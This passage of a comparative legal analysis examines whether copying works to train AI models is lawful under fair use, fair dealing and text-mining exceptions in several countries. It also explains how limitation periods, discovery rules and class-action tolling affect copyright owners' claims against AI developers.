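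Who must produce evidence matters more than the formal rule suggests. The developer must prove fair use, but the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost because their own evidence was thin. The lawyers in *Ross* also argued about who must prove market harm, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler's note on the hearing. Ross relied on *ASTM v UpCodes*, which the Third Circuit had decided on 7 April 2026. UpCodes runs a commercial website that republishes, word for word, building standards that legislators have incorporated into law. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc*, the court refused to order the site to stop because the company was likely to succeed in its fair use defence. The evidence of harm to sales of the standards was at best equivocal. Within six months, the same court ruled against Ross, another commercial legal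 database, although its copying was much less visible.

#### Pirated sources

Alsup doubted that a developer could ever justify downloading pirated copies of books it could have bought. Chhabria thought a court should consider the downloading in light of its purpose, which was training, and did not treat the source as decisive. Anthropic later settled the claims over the books it had pirated, so no appeals court reviewed Alsup's view.

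The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reads *Bartz* as making lawful sourcing a "threshold requirement" for fair use. That seems too strong, because Alsup found the training itself fair and condemned the separate act of building the pirated library. In practice the difference may be small, since a developer that trains on pirated books must first acquire them. The Copyright Alliance asks the New York court for a slightly different rule, under which knowingly using pirated material would weigh heavily against the defence as a whole.

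#### How far *Ross* reaches

The Third Circuit called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and pointed out that Ross's system generated no new text. Madigan, who works for the Copyright Alliance, still thinks the ruling should worry developers of generative AI (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want their work to circulate widely, thinks the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect an expression if there are very few ways to express the idea (*Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026). If it is right, many headnotes deserve no protection and Ross did not need fair use.

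Before the Third Circuit ruled, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, listed three ways in which Ross differs from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Its AI is not generative, the material it used was less creative, and it competed more directly with the copyright owner. Only the last puts Ross in a worse position than them. A company whose model can repeat passages of a novel has a harder case on the other two. Copyright lawyers expected other litigants to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The California and New York courts hearing most of the pending cases do not have to follow the Third Circuit. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* each depended on the evidence in the case.

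### Fair dealing and its two tests

To rely on fair dealing, a developer must have copied for a purpose that the statute lists, and the copying must also be fair. If the purpose is not on the list, the court never considers fairness, however harmless the copying was. Commonwealth countries disagree mostly about one word on the list, "research".

#### Canada

Canada's fair dealing exception covers research, private study, education, parody, satire, criticism, review and news reporting. The leading case is *CCH v Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004). Legal publishers sued the Law Society because its library in Toronto photocopied court reports and articles for lawyers who requested them. The Supreme Court of Canada held unanimously that the copying was fair dealing. It described the exception as a user's right that courts should not read restrictively, and said that research need not be private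 or non-commercial, so it includes research that lawyers do for paying clients.

The Court set out six factors for fairness: the purpose, character and amount of the copying, whether the user had alternatives, the nature of the work, and the effect on it. These overlap with the American factors, but the Court also held that a publisher cannot make copying unfair by offering a licence for it. A Canadian publisher therefore could not easily use the licensing argument that the Copyright Alliance makes in New York.

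A developer in Canada would probably pass the first test, since designing a model involves research if the term is read generously. Whether the copying is fair is much less certain. The developer copies whole articles, keeps them and sells the product, and its chatbot may take readers from the publisher. In *SOCAN v Bell* (2012), a case about short song previews in online music shops, the Supreme Court measured the amount copied by how much of each song people heard, not by the total of all previews. Under that approach, the size of a training dataset would not by itself decide this factor. The Ontario court hearing the news publishers' suit against OpenAI has so far ruled only on jurisdiction.

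#### The United Kingdom and Australia

In the UK, section 29 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act covers research only for a non-commercial purpose. A company that trains a model to sell therefore cannot rely on this research exception, so a court would not consider whether the training was fair.

Section 29A, which Parliament added in 2014, lets someone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, again only for non-commercial research. A publisher cannot remove this permission by contract. The researcher may not use the copy for another purpose or pass it to anyone else without the owner's permission, so a British university that built a training dataset could not simply hand it to a company. The German courts were more generous to LAION, an association with an image dataset. A Hamburg court held in 2024 that its downloading was scientific research, even though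 commercial developers later used the dataset.

In 2022 the British government proposed a copyright exception for text and data mining for any purpose, but withdrew it after the creative industries objected. In December 2024 a later government proposed an exception for commercial mining that would let rights holders opt out, and musicians and writers campaigned against that too.

Australia permits fair dealing for "research or study" without expressly excluding commercial research, but its courts have read the phrase narrowly. In *De Garis v Neville Jeffress Pidler* (1990), a company copied newspaper articles to supply press cuttings to paying clients. The Federal Court held that the company was not doing research, whatever its clients did with the cuttings. An AI developer has a somewhat stronger argument, because it analyses the articles itself, but that argument is untested.

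#### *ANI v OpenAI* in India

Section 52(1)(a) of India's Copyright Act permits fair dealing for "private or personal use, including research". Justice Amit Bansal refused ANI's request for an interim injunction but accepted that OpenAI had stored ANI's articles at least temporarily, so OpenAI needed the exception. BananaIP's *AI Training, Copyright and Fair Dealing* explains his reasoning.

Like the Canadian Supreme Court, Bansal treated section 52 as defining users' rights, to be interpreted broadly. He then had to explain how a company's training run could count as "private" and "research".

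- He considered the use private because OpenAI kept the dataset in a closed system that no member of the public could open or download.
- He considered training to be research because it involves collecting and analysing data, and repeatedly adjusting the model. A scientist does research before making an invention, and the later publication of the result does not make the research public.
- He did not think OpenAI's commercial aims mattered at this stage. Other parts of section 52 expressly limit themselves to non-commercial activity, and this one does not.

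ANI also argued that OpenAI had stored infringing copies. The statute mentions copies that are not infringing, but Bansal thought those words applied only to computer programs. ANI had not alleged that OpenAI bypassed a paywall or used an unlawful source, since anyone could read the articles on ANI's website.

On fairness, he found that ANI and OpenAI had different purposes, since ANI reports news while OpenAI trains a general model that can translate or write software. ANI had not shown that it had lost subscribers or advertising income. He also gave weight to the benefits of such models for education, science and people with disabilities.

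LiveLaw's *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* criticises the ruling for stretching the word "research". India has no text and data mining exception, and the article argues that the court in effect created one by interpretation, without an amendment from Parliament. It also doubts that a provision written for human readers covers a machine that processes entire collections. The doubt about "private" use seems at least as serious. Almost any company that copies material internally keeps its copies private, so on Bansal's reading the word excludes very little. His comparison with a scientist explains why training is research better than it explains why a commercial service's training is private.

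LiveLaw also objects to a court treating the difficulty of licensing millions of works as a reason to excuse the copying. It calls this a "striking inversion", because the difficulty could equally be a reason to build a licensing system. A committee set up by DPIIT, the Indian government department responsible for copyright, proposed such a system in a working paper in December 2025. Under the proposal, AI companies would receive a mandatory blanket licence for training and would have to pay for it. Owners like ANI would be paid but could not refuse the licence.

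### Rules written for text and data mining

Some legislatures have passed exceptions that allow works to be copied for computational analysis. Courts applying these exceptions do much less of the weighing that fair use and fair dealing require, and instead check whether set conditions are met.

#### The EU's Article 4

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as "patterns, trends and correlations". Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural institutions, and copyright owners cannot opt out of it. Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies, but only if the works are lawfully accessible, the copies are kept no longer than mining requires, and the owner has not reserved its rights.

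Lawyers have disputed whether the text-mining exception in Article 4 covers generative AI. In a 2024 study, the law professor Tim Dornis and the computer scientist Sebastian Stober argued that it does not, because generative training captures the expression in a work, while mining extracts information about it. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar took the opposite view in his November 2026 opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), he thinks Article 4 usually permits training on protected works. After considering the exception's text, context and purpose, he concludes that the three-step test does not require a different reading, and finds neither a conflict with normal exploitation nor unreasonable prejudice to owners (Szpunar, 2026).

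The broad definition supports Szpunar's reading. Dornis and Stober reasonably point to the purpose of the exception, since legislators in 2019 were thinking mostly of search and analysis. But the EU has since endorsed the wider reading in Article 53 of the AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to respect the Article 4 opt-out. That requirement would make little sense if Article 4 did not apply to them. Szpunar's view is still only advice, and he thinks the Court should not answer these questions in this case.

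He also sets limits on the exception. Cornelißen reports that developers may not collect from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, the unauthorised book collections that Anthropic and Meta used. The exception also doesn't settle whether the chatbot's answers are lawful. According to the CJEU press release, retrieving and reusing press articles in real time can infringe publishers' rights in certain circumstances. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, gives two: an answer that lets the reader skip the article, and scraping past a paywall. Facts remain free for anyone to use.

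Opting out is harder than it sounds. For online material, the directive expects a machine-readable reservation of rights. In the LAION case, the Hamburg trial court suggested that a plain sentence in a website's terms might be enough, since modern software can interpret it. In December 2025 the appeal court disagreed as far as 2021 was concerned. An Amsterdam court held in 2024 that publishers who had blocked a few named AI crawlers had not reserved their rights against a company whose crawler they had not named. A publisher therefore has to write its reservation broadly. Even then, it cannot control copies of its articles that other people post elsewhere.

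#### Japan's Article 30-4

Japan amended its Copyright Act in 2018, effective 1 January 2019. Article 30-4 lets anyone use a work, to the extent necessary, for purposes other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or letting someone else enjoy them. The statute lists data analysis as an example. The exception does not require lawful access, let rightsholders opt out or bar commercial use.

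The main limit on Japan's exception is that it does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. In non-binding guidance issued in 2024, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs said that a developer would cause such prejudice by copying a database for training without paying, if the publisher sells that database for use in data analysis. The exception may also be unavailable if a developer trains a model on one illustrator's pictures so that it will reproduce the illustrator's creative expression, because the developer then also intends people to enjoy that expression. The Agency warned developers not to knowingly collect from pirate sites, and said that those who did would be more likely to bear responsibility for infringing output.

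Japan's enjoyment test gives its courts a way to distinguish learning from copying, which the other regimes lack. The test will be difficult to apply to a general model, because the developer wants the model to write enjoyable stories but not to repeat any particular one.

#### Singapore's section 244, and Australia's refusal

Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis". Section 243 defines this to include using a work as an example to improve a computer program, and gives the example of training a program to recognise images, so developers need not argue about whether training counts as text mining. The exception covers commercial use, and contracts cannot override it.

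Section 244 is stricter about sources than the Japanese rule. The user must have lawful access to the work, and someone who gets around a paywall does not have it. A developer loses the exception if it knows that its copy is infringing, or if it should have known that the site it copied from was flagrantly infringing. It may use the copies only for data analysis and may share them only to let others verify results or to collaborate on research. The limit on sharing could cause trouble for developers who publish their weights. If a court agreed with the Munich judges in *GEMA v OpenAI* that a model can contain memorised lyrics, the developer would be supplying copies to everyone who downloads the model.

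In August 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, an economic advisory body, raised the possibility of a text and data mining exception. Writers, musicians and publishers objected, and in October 2025 the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, announced that the government would not introduce one. The government asked an advisory group to look at licensing instead.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Purpose limit | Commercial use | Lawful access | Opt-out | Pirated sources | Who must prove what |
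|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fair use | None fixed | Allowed, but counts against the user | Not a formal condition | None | Judges disagree | Developer proves fair use, though owners have lost for lack of evidence of harm |
| Canada, fair dealing | Statutory list, with "research" read broadly | Allowed, but may weigh against fairness | Not a formal condition | None | Untested for training | Developer proves purpose and fairness |
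| UK, section 29A | Non-commercial research | Excluded | Required | None | Excluded | Developer proves each condition |
| India, fair dealing (interim ruling) | Private use, including research | Allowed | ANI's articles were free online, so not tested | None | Left open | ANI had to show a prima facie case for an injunction |
| EU, Article 4 | Text and data mining | Allowed | Required | Yes | Excluded if obviously illegal, in Szpunar's view | Developer proves lawful access, and the owner probably proves its opt-out |
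| Japan, Article 30-4 | Use other than for enjoyment | Allowed | Not a condition | None | No automatic bar | Developer proves its purpose, and the owner probably proves unreasonable prejudice |
| Singapore, section 244 | Computational data analysis | Allowed | Required | None | Excluded if the developer knew, or in flagrant cases should have known | Developer proves each condition |
| Australia, fair dealing | Statutory list, read narrowly | Doubtful | Not a formal condition | None | Untested for training | Developer proves purpose and fairness |

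In the running example, the developer copied the publisher's articles onto American machines on 1 March 2021, so fair use decides the claim over that copying. If the articles were free to read, Alsup's reasoning would favour the developer, since it copied them from the publisher's own websites. The publisher's best answer would be evidence that the chatbot draws away the publisher's readers, which would bring the case closer to *Ross*.

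The same copying on machines in Britain would have infringed, because the developer is a company building a product. In India the developer could rely on Bansal's ruling, and in Canada it would have an arguable defence. Japan's Article 30-4 would cover the copying unless the publisher showed unreasonable prejudice, for example because it was already selling an archive for data analysis. In Australia the developer would probably lose.

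The results for Germany and Singapore depend on the date of copying, which the table does not show. Germany brought its version of Article 4 into force on 7 June 2021. On 1 March its mining exception covered only non-commercial scientific research, so the developer's lasting copies would have infringed. New copies made from 7 June would have been lawful unless the publisher had opted out. Singapore's section 244 took effect in November 2021, and earlier copying fell under an older, open-ended form of fair dealing. A developer that adds to a dataset over several years may therefore need a different defence for each batch.

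### Is fair use lenient and fair dealing strict?

The usual ranking holds for the UK and probably for Australia, where a commercial developer is likely to fail before the court considers how much good the model does or whether it harms anyone. It does not hold for India, where the court used a closed list and still reached a result as favourable to the developer as either Californian ruling. It is doubtful for Canada, because *CCH* made the first test much easier to pass. Canada and India differ from the UK because the British Parliament limited the research purpose to non-commercial research and their legislatures did not.

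The facts often matter more than the name of the defence. Ross would probably have lost almost everywhere. The British exception would not have helped because Ross was a business. Ross was also building a substitute for Westlaw, whereas Bansal found that ChatGPT was not a substitute for ANI. The Third Circuit noted that Ross had tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's credentials, which would have counted against it under rules that require lawful access. A developer that trains a general model on free web pages would have a good defence in Japan, Singapore, India and probably the United States, and in the EU if the owners had not opted out.

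The ranking of jurisdictions by leniency changes again when the books are pirated. Singapore and the EU are generous to commercial mining but exclude pirated books most clearly, while in the United States Judge Chhabria allowed Meta to train on them because the authors had not shown market harm. Which jurisdiction is most lenient can therefore depend on whether a developer uses lawfully bought or pirated books.

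Developers can know earlier under the text-mining rules than under fair use whether their copying is allowed. A company in Tokyo or Singapore can read the conditions before it starts. The Californian developer copied the articles in March 2021, but American judges first ruled on training a generative model more than four years later, in two decisions that disagreed about market harm.

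## How long a claimant has to sue

In some countries, a publisher that waited for the first American rulings on training a generative model, in June 2025, would already have lost the right to sue. A claimant who misses the limitation period loses, however strong the case is. Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026) reports that this happened to Elon Musk, who accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. In May 2026 a California jury decided that Musk had waited too long, so it never considered whether the accusation was true.

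Limitation periods differ in how long they last, when they start, and whether they have a final cut-off after which nobody can sue, even someone who could not have known of the wrong sooner. For AI training, the starting point usually matters most, because owners tend to learn about the copying years after it happened.

### Copyright time limits in five countries

In the United States, a copyright owner must sue "within three years after the claim accrued", according to the official text in govinfo's *Limitations on actions*. Congress did not define "accrued". Most federal appeals courts apply the discovery rule, under which the three years start when the owner discovers the copying or should have discovered it. On a stricter reading, they start on the day of the copying.

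Under section 43.1 of Canada's *Copyright Act* (1985), a copyright owner has three years from the infringing act to sue if it knew of the act at the time or could reasonably have been expected to. Otherwise, the three years run from when it first knew or could reasonably have been expected to know. The section sets no final deadline for owners who learn of the infringement late, and the court applies the limit only if the defendant raises it.

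The UK gives claimants longer to sue, but the period starts earlier. Under section 2 of the *Limitation Act 1980*, a claimant has six years from the date the cause of action accrued. In copyright, that is the date of the infringing act, whether or not the owner knew about it. Section 32 postpones the start if the defendant deliberately concealed a relevant fact.

India's Limitation Act 1963 gives an owner three years from the date of infringement to claim compensation. It has no general discovery rule, but it makes an exception where the defendant hid the claim by fraud.

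Germany applies the general rules of its Civil Code. The owner has three years to sue, counted from the end of the year in which it learned of the infringement and who was responsible for it, or would have learned this if it had not been grossly negligent. A claim for damages also expires ten years after it arose, regardless of what the owner knew.

In the example, the developer copied the articles on 1 March 2021 and the publisher found out on 1 September 2023. If each country's law covered that copying, the publisher would have had until these dates to sue.

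| Law | When the clock starts | Last day to sue |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1 March 2021, the copying | 1 March 2024 |
| United States, without a discovery rule | 1 March 2021, the copying | 1 March 2024 |
| United States, with a discovery rule | 1 September 2023, the publisher's knowledge | 1 September 2026 |
| Canada | 1 September 2023, the publisher's knowledge | 1 September 2026 |
| Germany | End of 2023, the year of knowledge | 31 December 2026 |
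| United Kingdom | 1 March 2021, the copying | About 1 March 2027 |

The publisher would have had only six months to sue under Indian law after finding out. The dates for the United States, Canada and Germany are uncertain, because a judge might decide that the publisher should have made enquiries when the chatbot came out on 1 December 2022. The American and Canadian periods would then have ended on 1 December 2025. Germany's would have ended on 31 December 2025, but only if the failure to enquire was grossly negligent.

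Part of the German claim survives after three years. An infringer still has to hand over what it gained at the owner's expense, and in a 2015 case about photographs of motorcycle parts, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that this includes the licence fee the infringer saved. The publisher could claim that fee until 1 March 2031.

By early December 2026 only the German and British limitation periods were still running. The publisher would also have had its best arguments on the merits under German and British law, but neither covers the copying, because the developer made its copies on American machines.

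The deadline also changes if a claimant relies on something other than copyright. The Canadian news publishers suing OpenAI say it broke their websites' terms of use, and a contract claim in Ontario normally has to start within two years of the claimant discovering it.

### How the American rules fit together

Under the American separate-accrual rule, each infringing act starts its own three-year period for suing. The leading case is *Petrella v MGM* (2014). Paula Petrella owned the copyright in her father's 1963 screenplay about the boxer Jake LaMotta, on which MGM had based the film *Raging Bull*. She renewed the copyright in 1991 but did not sue until 2009, and MGM argued that the delay should defeat her claim. The Supreme Court held that, because Congress had already set the time limit, she could sue over any copies MGM had made or sold in the three years before her suit, but MGM could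 keep what it had earned earlier.

An owner who did not know about an infringement may be able to sue over it years later under the discovery rule. Sherman Nealy, who ran a small record company in Florida, was in prison for much of the time that his former business partner was licensing their songs. In 2018 he sued over uses going back to 2008. The music publisher Warner Chappell argued that even if the discovery rule made his claims timely, he could recover money only for the last three years. In *Warner Chappell v Nealy* (2024) the Supreme Court rejected that limit by six votes to three, holding that an owner whose claim is timely can recover damages no matter how old the infringement is.

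The Court only assumed that the discovery rule was valid, because the parties had not asked it to decide that. Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, thought the Copyright Act almost certainly had no such rule except in cases of fraud or concealment. If a majority ever agrees with him, many claims over early training will have expired before the copyright owners knew they had them.

If the publisher in the example had sued in California on 1 August 2026, it could have claimed money under the discovery rule for the copying of March 2021, including a share of the profits the developer had made from it since. Without the rule, it could have sued only over copying since 1 August 2023.

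### What a publisher should have known

The discovery rule depends on what a reasonably diligent owner would have found out. The main ruling on this for AI training is Judge Sidney Stein's April 2025 opinion in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, in the Southern District of New York. The *Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, and eight newspapers led by the New York *Daily News* followed on 30 April 2024. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the claims over the datasets it built for GPT-2 and GPT-3 in 2019 and 2020, because the copying was more than three years old when the newspapers sued.

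OpenAI said it was "common knowledge" by 2020 that some of its training data included the newspapers' work. It cited a May 2020 Microsoft article about AI models that learned language from billions of public web pages. It also cited the *Times*'s own technology reporter, Cade Metz, who wrote on 24 November 2020 that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on nearly a trillion words from blogs, social media and the rest of the internet. OpenAI argued that a sophisticated publisher should have acted promptly on such news. The newspapers answered that OpenAI had to prove they knew or should have known, and that it had not done so.

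Stein sided with the newspapers. Copyright owners have no general duty to police the internet, and a defendant has to identify specific facts that would have prompted the particular owner to investigate. OpenAI had not explained why anyone at the newspapers would have read the Microsoft article in 2020. Even if someone had, neither article showed that OpenAI had copied the newspapers' work. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, had also refused to hold sophisticated owners to a stricter standard. Stein left room for OpenAI to raise the argument again if it finds evidence of what the newspapers actually knew.

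The Metz article was OpenAI's best evidence. If it had put the *Times* on notice the day it appeared, the newspaper would have sued 33 days too late. A newspaper that describes a company training on "the rest of the internet" could fairly suspect that its own site is included, but that suspicion is a weak basis for a lawsuit, especially as OpenAI was little known outside the industry until it released ChatGPT two years later. The lawyer Weigensberg concludes in McKool Smith's *Why OpenAI Opinion Provides Roadmap for Practitioners* (2025) that owners who learn only now about training from more than three years ago are not necessarily too late to sue.

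Claimants can sue too late, as an American sculptor did in a case unrelated to AI. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Hayden v. Koons* (2026), the sculptor made a Styrofoam work in Italy in the late 1980s, and Jeff Koons used it as the set for photographs that he turned into artworks. Galleries showed the artworks in Italy and elsewhere from about 1989. The sculptor said he first learned of them from a news article in 2019, and he sued in 2021. In July 2026 the Second Circuit held that a diligent owner in his position, immersed in Italian culture and close to the events, would have found out much earlier.

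These rulings differ mostly for two reasons. Stein was deciding whether to dismiss claims before the parties had exchanged evidence, while the court in *Hayden* already had the evidence. Koons also exhibited his copies in public, where anyone who knew the sculpture could recognise it, but outsiders can't see the articles in a developer's private training dataset.

Canadian judges also question the date a claimant gives for discovering its claim. Mondaq's *Court dismisses career college copyright case as time barred* describes a college that said it had learned only in 2011 that a man named Shokour was using its course materials, but its own letters showed it had worried about this in 2002. The court asked whether the college could have discovered the facts earlier with reasonable diligence, and dismissed the case.

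#### When a developer names its sources

A developer that names its training data has a better argument than OpenAI had that a claimant sued too late. John Carreyrou and several other authors sued Anthropic on 22 December 2025. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic moves to dismiss John Carreyrou's lawsuit* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that they were about a year late, because a paper it published on 9 December 2021 disclosed its use of Books3, the collection of pirated books in the Pile. Anthropic also argues that the plaintiffs had not said when they first learned of the copying.

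An author reading that paper would have had to know what Books3 was and then work out whether it held their books, which few could have done in 2021. In September 2023 *The Atlantic* published a search tool that let anyone look up an author's name in Books3, and a court could reasonably choose that as the date by which a diligent author should have known. On that view the authors sued in time. Anthropic also argued that Carreyrou had failed to allege that his books were in Books3, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that he should have known in 2021 that they were.

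As search tools improve, courts will probably treat claimants as having known about infringement sooner. Law360's *Image Search Technology Raises New Copyright Questions* reports a similar shift in photography, where software that can find decade-old online images is testing the limits of the discovery rule, although it still misses some infringements. If a cheap service could tell a publisher which of its articles a model had memorised, judges might start to expect publishers to use it. The Second Circuit has so far refused to start the limitation period merely because a claimant failed to search.

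### Secret training data

Developers have become more secretive about their sources. In 2020 OpenAI listed the datasets behind GPT-3 and their shares of the training mix. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave no details of how it had built the dataset.

Under a discovery rule, this secrecy gives owners more time to sue. If Stein is right that general statements about training on the web do not put a publisher on notice, a developer that says nothing more remains open to suit for years. Where a discovery rule applies, publishing a searchable list of sources would probably start the limitations period for every owner on the list. The summaries of training data that some laws now require may have part of that effect, depending on how specific they are.

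Where the time limit runs from the date of copying, secrecy instead helps the developer. Unless it can prove fraud, a copyright owner in India can lose its claim to compensation before anyone outside the company knows what was in the dataset. The fraud exception seems a poor fit for a developer that merely kept quiet.

British law is in between. If a defendant deliberately conceals a fact relevant to the claim, the six-year period starts only when the claimant discovers the concealment or could with reasonable diligence have discovered it. Section 32(2) of the *Limitation Act 1980* treats a deliberate breach of duty as concealment if the claimant is unlikely to discover it for some time.

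The UK Supreme Court interpreted the first of these rules broadly in *Canada Square v Potter* (2023), a case about a lender that had not told a customer how much commission it took on her loan insurance. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court decision on the meaning of deliberate concealment* (2023) explains that a defendant can conceal facts by keeping them secret from the claimant, even if it had no duty to reveal them. The Court required the secrecy to be intentional. It interpreted section 32(2) more strictly, so that it applies only if the defendant knew it was committing a breach.

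The first rule seems to apply to a developer that refuses to name its sources. The developer can reply that it never decided to hide anything from this particular publisher, because it crawled billions of pages without knowing whose they were. A judge would have to decide whether the secret is the whole dataset, which the developer plainly chose to withhold, or the copying of one publisher's articles. Treating it as the whole dataset seems better, because a developer should not be able to rely on having copied too much to notice whose work it took. If the publisher in the example won that argument, it would have until 1 September 2029 to bring its British claim.

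The argument is weaker under section 32(2), because a developer that honestly believed its training was lawful did not knowingly commit a breach. A company that knowingly downloaded books from a pirate library would find it hard to claim it had believed this.

### What starts a new clock

The publisher's prospects after September 2026 depend on whether something the developer did later, such as keeping the dataset, training another model on it or releasing a model, counts as a new infringement.

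Keeping the old dataset on a disk probably does not give the publisher a new claim in the United States, because storage without further copying is not a new reproduction. A new training run does, because it makes new copies. If the developer's engineers load the 2021 dataset again on 1 June 2024 to train a second model, the separate-accrual rule lets the publisher sue over the copies made that day until at least 1 June 2027. The claim covers only those copies, so the publisher can seek money connected with the second model but not the developer's earlier profits from the first.

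Developers can fairly object that this means an old dataset never becomes safe to use. An owner could ignore the training of three successive models and sue over the fourth, after the company had built a business on all of them. The judges in *Petrella* answered a similar complaint from MGM by saying that an owner may reasonably wait to see whether a use does any harm before paying for a lawsuit. The developer can also avoid the problem by not reusing the data, though that costs more than it would have cost MGM to stop selling a video.

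Releasing a chatbot need not involve copying anything. If the weights stay on the servers where the developer trained them, the release on 1 December 2022 makes no new copy of the articles and does not revive a claim over the training. If the developer publishes the weights, whether the limitation period restarts depends on whether they contain the work. If they do, as the Munich court held of the song lyrics in *GEMA*, every download in Germany starts a new limitation period, as does copying the weights to another German data centre. A ruling that weights contain copies would therefore give claimants more time to sue, as well as more places to do so.

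A separate time limit for suing applies to each answer that repeats a publisher's paragraph and to each copy a chatbot makes when it searches the web. ANI's evidence in Delhi mostly concerned recent answers, so the age of OpenAI's training data mattered less to its case than it would to a claim over training alone. A new answer gives the owner a claim over that answer but does not revive an expired claim over the training that made it possible.

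Some countries have special rules for continuing wrongs. Under section 22 of India's Limitation Act, a new limitation period begins at every moment while a "continuing tort" lasts. German judges divide a continuing infringement, such as leaving someone's photograph on a website, into separate days, each with its own three-year period. A copyright owner could try to argue that storing a dataset is a continuing wrong under either system. But the usual examples involve a work that the public can still see, whereas a private dataset only preserves the result of an earlier copy.

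Defamation law handles repeated acts more simply. Most American states follow a single-publication rule, under which the limitations period for a book or web page starts when it first appears, however many people read it later. A substantially new edition starts another period. A similar rule for AI would start one period at each model's release, and judges would have to decide when an update was big enough to count as a new model. Copyright law has no such rule, and adopting one would take away claims that copyright owners now have over a model's later answers.

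### Whose time limit a court applies

A publisher that has missed one country's deadline can rarely avoid it by suing in a country that allows more time, because most courts now take the time limit from the same law that governs the rest of the claim.

In the EU, Article 15(h) of the Rome II Regulation provides that the law governing a claim also governs its limitation period, including when the period begins and what interrupts or suspends it. Suppose the publisher sues in Munich on 15 December 2026. A claim under German copyright is in time but fails because the copying happened in the United States. American copyright covers the copying, but a claim under it is more than three months late because the German court must apply the American limitation period, not the longer German one.

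English courts used to treat limitation as procedural and apply their own time limits to claims governed by foreign law. The Foreign Limitation Periods Act 1984 now requires them to apply the foreign time limit, with exceptions for public policy and undue hardship. For most infringement claims, Article 15(h) of the Rome II Regulation, which the UK has kept, has the same effect, and the 1984 Act covers claims outside it.

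A claimant can lose because of a foreign rule that an English lawyer would regard as procedural. In *Pandya v Intersalonika* (2020), a British woman hit by a motorcycle in Greece issued her English claim within Greece's five-year limit but served it on the Greek insurer a few months after the limit expired. She was in time under English rules, but Greek law required her to serve the claim within the limit as well as issue it. The English judge applied the Greek rule and dismissed the claim. An owner who sues in London under a foreign copyright needs advice on what stops that country's time limit from running, as well as on how long the limit is.

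Canada treats limitation periods the same way. In *Tolofson v Jensen* (1994), the Supreme Court of Canada applied Saskatchewan's one-year limit to a crash in that province, although the injured passenger had sued in British Columbia.

Every federal court in the United States applies the same time limit to American copyright claims. For claims under foreign law, states traditionally applied their own limits, but many have passed "borrowing statutes" to discourage late claims from elsewhere. A California court will generally reject a claim that is already too late in the country where it arose, unless a Californian has held the claim since it arose. New York requires non-residents to meet both its own limit and the foreign one. If the publisher sued in California over alleged copying in India, it would normally have to meet the Indian deadline.

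#### Suing in the wrong country

A claimant can also run out of time in one country while suing in another. The Canadian authors whose claim against Meta failed in November 2026 might now want to sue in California, where the copying took place. Their Canadian lawsuit would not normally pause the three-year limit for suing in an American court. If they knew of the copying more than three years ago, they could be too late to sue in the only country whose copyright law covers it.

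Claimants have more protection when a judge sends a case abroad because a foreign court would be more convenient, since the judge can require the defendant to give up any limitation defence there. The defendants in *Piper Aircraft v Reyno* had agreed to do so in Scotland. A court that rejects a claim because its own copyright statute does not cover the copying usually sets no such condition. A careful claimant might therefore file a second suit in the developer's home country, or ask the developer for a standstill agreement, a contract that pauses the limitation period while the first case continues.

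### Class actions and the clock

In the United States, a class action pauses the time limit for suing for the people it claims to represent. The Supreme Court established this in *American Pipe v Utah* (1974) so that class members would not all have to file their own suits as a precaution. Someone who later leaves the class can sue alone with whatever time was left when the class action began. Since *China Agritech v Resh* (2018), that person cannot use the extra time to start another class action.

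A group of 102 authors is testing this rule against Anthropic in a suit over 875 works. They had opted out of the $1.5 billion settlement of *Bartz*, which a judge approved in July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic's reply* (2026), the company says these authors do not dispute that they are late if the clock started with the copying, and that one sentence invoking the discovery rule is not enough for 875 works. It also argues that *Bartz* did not stop the clock for two of their claims, because the class complaint never raised them. Those claims are that Anthropic kept a permanent library of pirated books, and that its BitTorrent software, which exchanges pieces of files with other users, passed on parts of the books while downloading them.

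The discovery rule could determine whether the claims in *Bartz* were on time. According to the *Order on Class Certification*, an Anthropic co-founder copied about five million books from the pirate library LibGen in June 2021. The class action began in August 2024, about three years and two months later. If the three-year clock started with the copying, there was no time left for the class action to preserve, and the first plaintiffs were themselves late to sue over that copying. If it started when the authors should have known about the copying, most of the period could still have been available.

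Anthropic's argument about the library is less convincing than its argument about uploading. Judge Alsup refused to excuse the library in the *Bartz* ruling, so the company can hardly say the class action gave it no warning of that claim. Uploading involves a different right (distribution) and different evidence. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to pause discovery* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the authors would need to reconstruct network traffic from 2021 and 2022. Judge P. Casey Pitts has set a hearing on the motions to dismiss for 17 December 2026.

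The American rule gives little help to copyright owners in other countries. The certified *Bartz* class covered only books registered with the U.S. Copyright Office, and many foreign authors never register theirs. The UK's Limitation Act does not pause the time limit on a British copyright claim when someone files a class action in California. Ontario suspends the limitation period for members of class actions brought under its own statute but makes no general provision for foreign class actions.

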